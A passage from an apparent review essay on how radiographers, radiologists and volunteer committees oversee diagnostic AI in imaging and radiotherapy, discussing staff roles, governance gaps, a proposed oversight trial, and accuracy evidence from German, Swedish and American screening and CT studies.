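The other Danish hospital used AI in breast screening. For low-risk mammograms, the software replaced one of the two radiologists, and another radiologist stepped in if the software and the remaining radiologist disagreed. Two radiologists still read the riskier mammograms.

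This changed the radiologists' own work. Readers could see on the screen whether the first reader was a colleague or the AI, so they knew how risky the case was before they looked at it. One said they now checked the AI's marks for errors "instead of reading the images objectively". Another often ignored the software because it slowed them down, and feared becoming a "machinist" who served it. The head of department found that junior radiologists were losing practice, and limited the AI's role so that these juniors would still get complex cases.

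Galsgaard and Buch studied a small number of people in the early months of both projects, so their work shows how such arrangements can go wrong, but not how often they do. In Britain, radiographers became mammogram readers because the breast screening programme needed a second person to read each mammogram. If software can be the second reader, as the EDITH trial is now testing in England, the programme will need fewer human readers, and radiographers may find it harder to become readers. In an editorial on Chen and colleagues' study, two Yale radiologists treated trained radiographers and AI as alternative ways to reduce the same workload.

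### Drawing organs for radiotherapy

Staff in English radiotherapy departments have had a much happier experience with AI, but they use it to plan treatment for patients already diagnosed with cancer. Before treatment, someone has to draw around the healthy organs near the tumour on up to a hundred slices of a CT scan, so that the radiation can avoid those organs as far as possible. This is called contouring, and AI can now produce the first draft.

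Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people at five cancer centres for *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*: 15 radiographers and dosimetrists (who plan the radiation dose), nine clinical scientists and eight oncologists. All reported benefits from AI. One scientist said that contouring by hand took half an hour to two hours per patient, while the software took five or ten minutes, plus time for review.

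The software makes some crude mistakes. One centre treats some patients lying face down, and a radiographer there said that for these patients the software swaps left and right and may draw the top of the thigh bone outside the body. An oncologist estimated that about 2% of the drafts were bad enough to need redoing from scratch.

According to Baeza and colleagues, nobody minded because staff gave up only part of the task. The software does the tedious first draft, and people correct it. An oncologist still approves the contours and the treatment plan, so no profession has lost authority. Mistakes are also easy to see. A trained person can tell by looking whether a line follows the edge of the bladder, but can't check a 70% cancer risk score that way.

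Opinions of diagnostic AI are more mixed. *The AI of the Beholder* (Scarbrough, 2024) found that some people in NHS radiology thought AI reduced their control over their work, while others thought it complemented or increased that control.

In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) used the records of 626 patients from eight departments to count who reviewed the contours. When people drew the contours by hand, oncologists drew 86% of them and reviewed all of them. When AI drew them, dosimetrists did 43% of the first reviews, oncologists 38%, therapeutic radiographers 14%, and medical physicists and advanced practitioners the rest.

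This is unusually clear evidence that AI can shift checking from doctors to other staff, but the figures cover only the first review, and an oncologist is still responsible for approving the plan. The AI and manual cases also came partly from different departments, so some of the difference may reflect local staffing.

The shift did not get patients treated sooner. The median time from planning scan to treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software finished its drawings on the day of the scan, but these often had to wait for a pre-booked review session. Most departments had not formally reviewed their procedures after introducing the AI. The Japanese guidelines put this kind of review first, and it might have shown that drawing was not the only bottleneck.

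Reviewers also need to know what a good contour looks like, so the English centres still teach juniors to draw by hand before they use the software. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, 92% of those who used such software found it helpful. Nearly half of all respondents, however, worried that trainee doctors would learn less anatomy.

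### Do radiographers want to lead?

Checking an AI's output is a smaller job than deciding which AI to buy or when to switch it off. Walsh, St John-Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Radiographers’ readiness for artificial intelligence (AI) leadership*, asked 273 British radiographers and students about leading this kind of work. About 62% said the profession was not well prepared to lead the introduction of AI, and 55% said they would not feel confident leading in a workplace that used it.

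These answers are less surprising given that 56% of respondents had never used AI at work and only about 29% had had any structured teaching on it. Respondents who used AI daily or did research on it were more confident, and women were less confident than men. Walsh and colleagues argue that low confidence reflects a lack of experience and support rather than a lack of ability. This is plausible, but a survey of opinions can't establish it.

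When asked what a lead radiographer for AI would do, respondents most often mentioned teaching colleagues, followed by quality assurance. Buying AI came up only four times, so most of them imagined looking after a system that somebody else had chosen. One complained that scientists and physicists drive these changes while radiographers "are taken along for the ride".

Policy may encourage this view. Walsh and colleagues point out that the Royal College of Radiologists expects radiologists to lead on AI strategy, while national policy gives radiographers no equivalent role. Respondents also wanted protected time for this work, which is otherwise unpaid and added to a full clinical day. One said that radiographers without protected time "are being set up to fail".

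The answers date from summer 2023, and many more NHS radiographers have worked with AI since. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and a conference, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. If so, radiographers as a whole may have been even less prepared at the time than the respondents.

### Shortages and closeness to the image

The main argument for sharing the work is the shortage of radiologists. But radiographers are in short supply too. Inverarity and colleagues describe chronic shortages of radiographers, physicists and oncologists in English radiotherapy. Giving radiographers more to do helps only if the AI or someone else takes other work off them. At the Danish knee clinic, the radiographers ended up spending more time on each patient.

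A better argument is that radiographers are there when the image is made, so they know about problems with it that can cause the software to make errors. The radiographer whose centre treats patients face down knew when to distrust the contours. This knowledge makes radiographers well suited to supervising image quality, but it doesn't teach them to recognise disease, so they need further training before they can supervise a diagnosis.

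### The dispute over scope of practice

A profession's scope of practice is the set of tasks its members may legally perform. In the United States, the dispute over whose scope should include reading images is mostly about nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have more clinical training than most nurses or technologists but are not doctors. In *Experts urge caution for image interpretation by NPPs*, Allegretto reports that their share of the scans read in doctors' offices for Medicare patients rose from 2.5% in 2013 to 5.5% in 2022.

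Radiologists object that this is bad for patients. A study led by Eric Christensen of the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute found that patients were more likely to have a repeat scan within 90 days if one of these practitioners rather than a radiologist had read the first. The odds were 35% higher for X-rays and more than twice as high for ultrasound and MRI. Radiologists' groups have also lobbied against changing the law. In California, they got lawmakers to remove permission to interpret images from a bill that lets nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision.

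The repeat scans are a reason for concern, but they don't show that only doctors can read images. A scan may be repeated because the reader made a mistake or was cautious, or because the patient was sicker. Christensen himself says the problem lies mainly outside radiology practices. A nurse practitioner who reads an occasional X-ray in a family doctor's office has little in common with a British radiographer who has trained to read mammograms, works alongside a second reader and has their results monitored. The American figures are a good argument against letting people read scans without such training and support.

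Shortages may lead these practitioners to share the work in any case. In December 2024 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on letting them read chest X-rays for pneumoconiosis, a lung disease that miners and other workers get from inhaling dust. Only specially certified radiologists may do this now, and fewer radiologists are seeking the certificate.

### Missing clinical context

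Jonathan Medverd, a radiologist in Seattle, argues that even a narrow task such as reading bone X-rays takes broad knowledge. The reader has to understand disease and medical physics, and often compare the X-ray with other kinds of scan. Someone who has learned only to spot fractures may miss a tumour in the same bone.

Not knowing the patient's history matters less in breast screening, where most of the women are healthy and readers are looking for one disease. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that focused training is enough there. The history matters more when a patient has symptoms that could have several causes. Adding AI doesn't necessarily help, because software that analyses only the image lacks the history too, so a radiographer could agree with it and still be wrong. The Japanese rule on urgent findings sensibly has technologists report what they see and leaves the diagnosis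 to a doctor.

### More work without more authority

Radiographers have their own reason to be wary of AI. In *Reconfiguring work*, Aristidou (2026) expects AI to shift tasks such as measuring and prioritising scans towards radiographers and technologists, and to create new work in checking its output. She notes that in most countries radiologists would remain legally responsible for the diagnosis. Her forecast is not a finding, but it fits the Danish knee clinic well, where radiographers had to act on the AI's results and face the patients but had no official power to overrule it.

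The contouring departments show that this isn't inevitable. Dosimetrists and radiographers there can correct the AI's work, and everyone knows that an oncologist has the final say. Many diagnostic departments have yet to settle who can correct the AI and who has the final say. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments* (2026) reports that developers and health professionals in England complained of unclear governance within the NHS. Gaube and colleagues want supervisors to have authority. For radiographers who check an AI, that should at least include holding back a result they think is wrong until a doctor has looked at it.

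## Who takes on oversight voluntarily, and what changes when it is assigned?

Radiologists who read scans with AI check its output case by case, but this doesn't include monitoring the system's overall performance. Few jobs in a radiology department have traditionally included that monitoring, and in many hospitals the staff who now do it volunteered.

### Committees that staff started themselves

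Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, about how hospitals govern AI in radiology. Eight were radiologists, and another eight were classed as radiation oncologists, a label that in this study includes medical physicists and clinical scientists. The rest were researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator. Fifteen had worked on AI governance in their hospital, a professional society or both.

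Arrangements varied widely across the interviewees' 15 institutions, and about as much in the UK as in the US, although the NHS is more centralised. The British government has paid for stroke-detection software in English hospitals and later set up a fund for other diagnostic AI, but each hospital works out for itself how to run what it gets. A British radiologist worried that some hospitals were doing this badly because they lacked staff and equipment. An American physicist called AI "the Wild West in medicine" and said their own hospital was still writing its policy.

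An American radiologist explained how a department can end up with nobody in charge of its AI tools. AI tends to arrive one small tool at a time, until the department realises that it has five and isn't tracking the quality of any of them. By contrast, no one would expect a radiologist to start reading CT scans without having trained on CT.

When a hospital had a committee, motivated clinicians had usually started it. Ganesh and colleagues call them "governance entrepreneurs" because they commit time and risk their reputations in the hope of a later benefit. Some had this work in their job descriptions, but many did it unpaid on top of their other duties. Some hospitals relied on medical students or residents (doctors in specialist training), who would soon leave.

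### What a hospital gains from volunteers

The volunteers spoke of goodwill, and a British clinical scientist said they did the work "because we think it's the right thing to do", not for money. But they also had something to gain, because many of those who pushed for formal oversight were scientists rather than radiologists, and a committee gives them a say. One said that their profession rarely reaches senior posts in NHS trusts, so managers "wouldn't even know to come and find us".

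Their self-interest is useful to the hospital because they often know things about software that its users don't. One clinical scientist told a radiologist that a CE mark, which shows that a product has met European requirements for sale, doesn't prove that the software works on a particular hospital's patients. The radiologist had thought it did, and had already deployed several AI tools.

Volunteers also take on problems that nobody has asked them to solve. Some hospitals first run new software in "shadow mode", in the background, while staff collect data on its performance. A radiologist said that purchasing rules in the UK had no real mechanism for testing a product on local scans, so the hospital could only ask companies for evidence and score it. The radiologist was trying to persuade the purchasing department to treat AI differently, which an overseer with no interest in the job might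 well not have done.

### Where goodwill runs out

People volunteer for what interests them, so oversight is uneven. An American physicist noticed that radiologists focused on software that detects disease, while physicists focused on software that helps acquire the image. The physicist worried that nobody was writing rules for all of it.

Coverage also differs between hospitals. All but one of the American interviewees worked at academic medical centres, which tend to be well resourced. The exception was a radiologist whose hospital relied on vendors to report how well their own products performed, because it couldn't afford to check. Ganesh and colleagues had no access to staff at poorer hospitals, so their study probably makes oversight look better than it is.

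Money is a problem even for keen volunteers. Some in the UK fund their work through short-term grants, fellowships or charities, and the monitoring may stop when the funding ends. A resident who has spent a year testing a tool also takes much of that knowledge along when moving to the next hospital.

Volunteers also depend on senior managers for whatever authority they have. A member of one American committee said that it rarely rejects software and usually asks for better documentation, because clinicians might go around the committee if it refused too forcefully. Committees elsewhere act as a "toll booth" and turn products away. Some scientists complained that hospitals expected them to advise on quality assurance but didn't involve them in the purchase.

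The biggest gap in oversight appears once the software is in use. A radiation oncologist at a British academic centre said that the initial approval takes so much work that later monitoring becomes "an afterthought". Departments are surprised when the committee asks for monthly reports. The same interviewee pointed out that audits and appraisals would be routine if a member of staff did the AI's work.

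That is one person's view, but other interviews support it. A British clinical scientist saw little point in planning how to monitor AI until people agreed who was responsible for it. Some committees leave the job to an enthusiastic clinician or to whoever wanted to buy the product. This is awkward because the person who argued for the software would also have to report it if the software didn't work.

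Volunteers understandably do more before a purchase than after it. Choosing new software is interesting and ends with a decision, while monitoring is repetitive and continues indefinitely. A hospital that relies on volunteers' enthusiasm should expect to have too little of it for monitoring.

Ganesh and colleagues sought out people with experience of AI governance and recruited partly through professional contacts, so they heard little from people who had given up oversight work or never volunteered for it. The study shows how volunteer oversight arises and where it runs into difficulty, but not how common it is or whether it leaves patients worse off.

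### When the new work goes to someone else

Assigning the work fills some of these gaps, but it can overload whoever gets it. *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification* (Kellogg, 2022) describes how this happened in the primary care department of an American medical centre. The software there applied set rules to patients' records and flagged anyone due for a vaccine, a diabetes test or a cervical smear. It was far simpler than an AI that reads scans, but the department faced the same question of who should check the output, and when.

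Kellogg observed the department for almost two years, from October 2012, and shadowed its staff more than 400 times. The doctors welcomed the software but didn't want it to decide who got a vaccine, so they had medical assistants, who prepare patients for the doctor, go through the software's flags the day before each clinic. The assistants then took the list to the doctor for approval in a short meeting.

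A doctor who had volunteered led each team, and a grant paid for the leaders' extra administrative work. The assistants were assigned the checking with no time set aside for it. One told Kellogg, "And nothing went away. Stuff was just added."

The assistants attended the meetings where doctors planned all this, but they said nothing because they feared being seen as "troublemakers". Kellogg calls this a participation problem, meaning that people with little power don't feel safe enough to say what is wrong, even when they are included in the planning. Managers took an interest only when two of the best assistants started looking for other jobs, and then let the assistants spend the first half of each staff meeting on their own so they could raise complaints as a group without anyone being named.

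The assistants complained mainly about having to cover the department's blood laboratory. Managers often sent them there when their doctors weren't seeing patients, which was the only time they had to check the software. The assistants proposed that doctors send patients to the hospital's main laboratory downstairs whenever the department's own was short of staff.

The plan would work only if enough doctors joined in. Managers asked the team leaders to try it as a pilot that they could reverse. The pilot soon had a problem because patients who came only for a blood test still had to go upstairs first to collect printed labels. The managers had the record system changed so that the laboratory downstairs could print them.

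There was also a free-rider problem. Every doctor benefited when assistants had time to check the software, but each preferred that other doctors' patients wait downstairs. Managers used electronic records to see who was cooperating and told the team leaders. One leader told the team it was doing worse than the other teams, which "helped light a fire", and most of its doctors then complied.

Kellogg proposes letting each team try its own way of working, then having a central group compare the results and revise both the routines and the software. This group has to include the people who do the extra work. The cycle then repeats, because each solution tends to create new problems.

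It did so twice more while she was there. Some doctors disagreed with the software's vaccine rules and expected assistants to correct for this. Temporary assistants couldn't keep up, so the permanent ones ended up doing their checking too. Managers replaced the temporary staff and had two of the rules rewritten. One had flagged everyone over 50 for the shingles vaccine, and the doctors agreed to change the age to 60.

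Then doctors began adding requests of their own, and one had an assistant spend more than an hour a day searching records. Managers drew up a standard list of tasks, and doctors agreed to assess assistants only on those. The doctor who had asked for the record searches stopped after the team leader showed the whole team how much time the assistants spent on each doctor's patients.

Staff in all three groups said they were better off, and the managers said they had stopped losing assistants. But the study covered a single department with no comparison group, and Kellogg did not measure whether more patients got their vaccines. The managers also had a reason to help, since they needed to keep their assistants, and might not have done so in a hospital that could easily replace them.

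### The same problems with scans

Kellogg's three problems are easy to recognise in radiology. The colleague at the Danish knee clinic who caught the software's error, and later regretted it, had a participation problem despite having helped choose the software.

Everyone in a department benefits if readers log the AI's mistakes, but each entry takes a reader's time, and a log with too few entries is of little use. For example, suppose readers notice an average of 20 errors a month, and this rises to 30 after a software update. If they log every error, the rise stands out, because chance alone would produce 30 or more in only about one month in 50. If they log one error in five, the monthly count rises from about four to about six. Chance alone would produce six or more in roughly one month in five, so nobody could tell whether the update had made the software worse.

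A volunteer who keeps the log can only ask colleagues to fill it in, while a manager can make it part of their job and see who isn't doing it. This is a good reason to assign at least the routine part of monitoring, provided the hospital also takes away some other work.

Hospitals would find part of Kellogg's remedy harder to apply to diagnostic AI. The managers she describes could have a vaccine rule rewritten, but a hospital generally can't rewrite certified software it has bought. A central group could still change how staff use the product, press the manufacturer for a correction, or stop using it.

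### Voluntary in name

Some clinicians supervise AI without being ordered to, but have little choice. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed five radiologists, four urologists and two radiation oncologists in Belgium in late 2025. Seven of the 11 doctors had already used AI in their practice.

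The radiologists in particular felt pressure to adopt the software. One said that they could decide as a group that they didn't need it, but "there may be a feeling that we could miss the boat". Another expected companies to keep pushing their products until doctors depended on them. Some doctors also worried that others would judge them against the software's results.

Adopting the software then meant supervising it. The radiologist who had talked about missing the boat said that it saved no time, because they still read the scans as they always had and also had to interpret what the software marked, including its false alarms. Another said that if radiologists still had to supervise everything and carry the responsibility, "then it's not worth the money".

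Clinicians who choose to use a diagnostic tool can end up supervising it without having chosen that role. A radiologist could avoid the role by refusing the software, but would risk seeming behind the times. The role is meaningfully voluntary only if people can decline it without harming their careers and those who accept it can give up some other work.

Not everyone resented the role. One radiologist wanted doctors to steer how AI develops and thought hospitals should invest in a team to plan for it. The study included only five radiologists, so it can't show which attitude is more common. Four of the five had answered an invitation sent through the Belgian Society of Radiology, and people with strong views may be more likely to reply. The interviews also opened with a description of a planned AI tool, so some answers concern what doctors expected rather than what they had experienced.

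Supervision can also fall to a radiologist because a colleague trusts the AI. A British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about a night when software reported bleeding in a patient's brain and the radiologist on duty disagreed. The treating doctor had seen the AI's result and insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital to confirm that there was no bleed. The radiologist on duty spent part of the night defending a human reading against the software, though nobody had assigned that work.

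### How five NHS departments drew their staff in

Some staff begin to supervise AI because their department joins a trial. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, visited five departments that were testing software for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. They held 34 interviews with hospital staff, 11 before the software arrived and 23 afterwards. The software was each department's first AI tool, and only two interviewees had experience with such tools.

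The trial randomly assigned weekdays to AI triage or usual care. On triage days, X-rays from family doctors went to a radiologist or reporting radiographer for immediate reading if the software flagged them as suspicious, and some patients could have a CT scan the same day. On the other days, the X-rays stayed in their usual order, but readers could still see the AI's result, so anyone reporting these X-rays came across the software whichever day they worked.

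The departments chose to join, and two others that had planned to take part decided against it. Their reasons for declining might have been the most useful evidence, but the researchers had ethics approval to visit only the sites that used the software. Stavropoulou and colleagues don't report whether individual readers could opt out, and a department's consent doesn't mean that its staff consented.

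The staff at least got training first, and the company worked closely with them in the early weeks. The rollout of one stroke-detection tool in Britain went worse. A radiologist in Ganesh and colleagues' study said that nobody had properly consulted the people who would use it, which set them against it, and that some switched it off. Consultation may prevent some of the resentment that comes with an assigned role, even though the role is still not voluntary.

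It also matters whether the software solves a problem that staff have. One of the five departments employed 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT scans. Staff there expected little benefit from faster triage but thought it might help departments with fewer staff.

Staff learned in training that the AI supported their decisions and that they remained responsible for the report. This seems to have made some radiographers more cautious. They tended to accept the software's flags even when they suspected a false alarm, because they would have to answer for a missed cancer. This evidence comes from interviews, not observation, so it's unclear how often this happened. But it suggests that telling people they are responsible can weaken their supervision by making them less willing to overrule the AI.

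### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have directly compared volunteers with assigned staff in imaging or closely related work. The interview studies can't substitute for that comparison. The volunteers in Ganesh and colleagues' study worked mostly at hospitals with money and expertise, so if they proved better at supervising AI than assigned staff elsewhere, the reason might be the hospital rather than the volunteering.

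A trial could separate the differences between volunteers and other staff from the effects of assignment itself. It would recruit departments that are about to install the same AI tool and ask all eligible staff, in confidence, whether they would like to oversee it. In half the departments, chosen at random, the head would ask for volunteers and draw one by lot. In the other half, the head would appoint someone drawn by lot from all eligible staff, willing or not. All overseers would get the same training, authority and protected hours.

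Comparing the two halves would show which policy works better, and the confidential answers would help explain why. Some of the overseers appointed by the head would have been willing anyway, and comparing them with the unwilling ones would show whether volunteers are better suited to the work. Comparing the willing appointees with the volunteers would show whether it matters how someone gets the job.

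The trial should also randomly assign some overseers half a day of protected time a week and others none. Protected time may well matter more than whether the overseers volunteered. If it does, hospitals could pay for those hours instead of arguing about who should do the work.

Researchers could measure how well people supervise by planting faults in a test copy of the software's results, where the faults couldn't affect patients, and recording how long each overseer takes to notice and act. They should also count how many overseers are still in the role two years later, since losing people is one of the main risks of relying on volunteers.

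Such a trial would need about 190 departments, each with one planted fault, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if overseers caught 70% of the faults in one half of the departments and 50% in the other. Planting several faults in each department would reduce that number. Staff would also have to consent, and those who most dislike the idea of supervising AI would probably refuse, so the trial might understate the harm of appointing unwilling people.

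European law may allow a cheaper but weaker test. The AI Act's duty to assign oversight starts in August 2028, and many older products are exempt. Researchers could compare how quickly staff notice and report faults in exempt and covered products, before and after that date. Newer software may differ from older software in other ways, which would make the result harder to interpret. Hospitals would also have to start collecting data soon to have figures from before the change.

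## What happens to accuracy when clinicians choose whether to use the AI?

A hospital can let clinicians decide whether to consult the AI, or set a protocol that fixes when the software runs and what follows from its result. It is hard to find out which gives more accurate readings, because clinicians don't choose at random. The scans they read with AI differ from those they read without it, and clinicians who are keen to use the AI may differ from reluctant ones.

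The best evidence comes from three large studies. In Germany, radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI. In Sweden, they followed a protocol that determined whether they used it. In an American health system, radiologists could ignore the AI, and researchers tracked how often they disagreed with it over five years.

### How choice distorts a comparison

In the invented screening programme described earlier, 60 of 10,000 people have cancer and readers find 80% of the cancers. Suppose the readers now use an AI for half of the examinations, but still find 80% of cancers with or without it. They tend to use the AI when something on the image worries them, so the examinations read with it include 35 of the 60 cancers.

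| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cancers present | 35 | 25 |
| Cancers found | 28 | 20 |
| Found per 1,000 examinations | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The AI seems to raise detection by 40%, though it had no effect. Even with a million examinations, the estimate would be just as wrong, and its small margin of error would make it look reliable.

Letting readers choose when to use the AI can also hide a real benefit. If they use it mainly for easy images, the AI half might contain only 25 cancers and the other half 35. Even if the software raised sensitivity from 80% to 88%, readers would find 22 cancers with it (4.4 per 1,000) and 28 without it (5.6 per 1,000), so the software would look harmful despite improving detection.

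Comparing sensitivity instead of detection would avoid the problem, but researchers can't calculate it until the missed cancers surface.

### Germany: 119 radiologists free to choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara cites this study in support of its autonomous software and employs some of the authors.

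Two radiologists read each mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with at least one senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman. For the study, each radiologist could read any examination either in Vara's viewer, which showed the AI's results, or in their existing software.

Vara's viewer helped radiologists in two ways. It tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and the tag appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images unaided. If they saw nothing suspicious, the viewer showed a warning and marked the place, and the radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

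Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one reader had used the AI.

While the study was still running, the researchers learned that some radiologists were using Vara's viewer to read all the examinations tagged as normal, then switching to their old software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four views of the breasts at once, a feature that helps with difficult images, and because a case was easier to discuss if everyone had marked it in the same software. This caused what Eisemann and colleagues call "severe selection bias", and they had to replace their original analysis plan.

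The bias resembled the second invented example, because difficult examinations were concentrated in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 7%. Separating the examinations by the AI's tag shows how much the bias distorted this comparison.

| | AI group: cancers found | Per 1,000 | Control group: cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
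| Tagged normal | 20 of 154,891 | 0.1 | 25 of 107,164 | 0.2 |
| Not tagged normal | 1,659 of 105,848 | 15.7 | 1,177 of 93,915 | 12.5 |
| All | 1,679 of 260,739 | 6.4 | 1,202 of 201,079 | 6.0 |

Nearly all the cancers were in examinations without the normal tag. Among those examinations, the AI group's detection rate was a quarter higher than the other group's. If both groups had contained the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations as the whole study, the overall rates would have been about 6.9 in the AI group and 5.6 in the other.

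### Adjusting for the choice

That calculation corrects for the tags but not for differences between radiologists. Some used the AI far more than others, and those who used it more may also have been better or worse at finding cancer. Eisemann and colleagues therefore estimated a propensity score for each examination, which is the probability that its readers would use the AI, given who they were and whether the software had tagged the images as normal.

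They then applied overlap weighting, which weights each examination in the AI group by its probability of being in the control group, and each control examination by its probability of being in the AI group. Suppose two radiologists use the AI for 90 of 100 similar examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so both groups add up to nine. Two colleagues who use it for 50 of 100 contribute 25 to each group. Two who always use it contribute nothing, because they have no examinations without AI for comparison. The result therefore mostly describes radiologists who used the AI for some examinations and not for others.

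After weighting, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The recall result depends much more on the adjustment than the detection result does. In the raw data, the AI group recalled more women, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, although it had more of the easy examinations. Adjusting for the normal tags alone widens this gap to about 47 against 36. The gap disappears only after the analysis also accounts for who read the images. The readers who used the AI most apparently recalled more women anyway, or worked at sites that did. This is plausible because recall habits vary, but the conclusion that the AI caused no extra recalls depends on the statistical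 model being right.

When the researchers tested the model, adding the women's age, breast density and screening round did not change the estimate for detection, and adjusting for each radiologist separately gave an increase of 19.0%. They also ran the analysis on a sham intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%, which they take to mean that no bias remained. But the plausible range ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test can't rule out a remaining bias larger than half the reported gain.

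Weighting also can't make the control group fully independent of the AI. A radiologist who changed viewers because an examination had no normal tag already knew the software hadn't cleared it. That knowledge may have made some control readings more careful, in which case the study understates the AI's benefit.

The safety net provides evidence that doesn't depend on the control group. It warned radiologists about 2,233 examinations. They accepted the warning for 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0, so the warnings seem to explain much of the improvement. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong, because the other reader might have caught some of them.

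The benefit to the women is less clear. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct. Some of these cases would never have caused harm, so treating them means unnecessary surgery. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The study needs two to three years of follow-up to show whether fewer women later fall ill with a cancer that screening missed.

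### Sweden: the protocol decides

The Swedish trial, MASAI, already has that follow-up. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

Radiologists in the AI group did not choose which examinations the software assessed. It scored each one from 1 to 10, and a fixed rule used the score to set how many radiologists read the examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

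The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29%, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

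The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly met this goal, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

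Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. A difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the programme cut its reading by 44% and missed cancers did not become much more common, which is still impressive.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so it rises even if the extra cancers are harmless and would otherwise never have been diagnosed. But Gommers and colleagues found the improvement for invasive cancers and not for those confined to the ducts, which makes that explanation less likely.

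### What randomisation settles and what it doesn't

Random assignment in the Swedish trial avoided the problem that forced the German researchers to change their plan, because radiologists could not steer difficult mammograms into one group. With more than 50,000 women in each group, differences in age, breast density or risk should largely cancel out. The higher detection rate in Sweden is therefore almost certainly an effect of the new way of reading mammograms.

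The trial tested that way of reading as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of the marks on the images, knowing the risk score, and giving a radiologist fewer mammograms to read. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* includes outside comment on other limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

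MASAI also had no group in which radiologists could choose whether to use the AI. Comparing its 29% with the German 17.6% does not establish that a protocol works better than free choice, because the two programmes used different software and showed its results at different moments. In Germany two radiologists read every mammogram, while most mammograms in the Swedish AI group had one reader. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and so could chance, since the German range reaches 30.8%.

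Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the groups comparable without randomising anyone by comparing different combinations of readers on the same women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. This design shows what the AI adds if nobody can skip it, but it provides little evidence about radiologists who see its results and decide for themselves whether to act on them.

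The reduction in reading workload depends on a protocol. In the MASAI trial, it was 44% because a rule removed the second reader from most examinations. If each radiologist could decide whether to trust the score, the programme would still have to keep a second radiologist available. In the German study, where use of the AI was optional, two radiologists still read every mammogram. They spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but nobody timed readings in the control group, and normal images may be quicker to read anyway.

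Eisemann and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. The workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. However, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among those examinations, and these women would instead have received an all-clear.

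### Blood clots in the lungs: five years of optional use

Both breast screening studies cover the early months of working with an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists for longer. It covers 117,063 CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans came from eight sites of an American academic health system, where 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites installed the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Many of the scans predate the installation, and AI results are available for 53,880.

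When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious slice. Radiologists could look at the preview or ignore it. In nearly all cases they had opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the AI served as a second opinion more than as triage.

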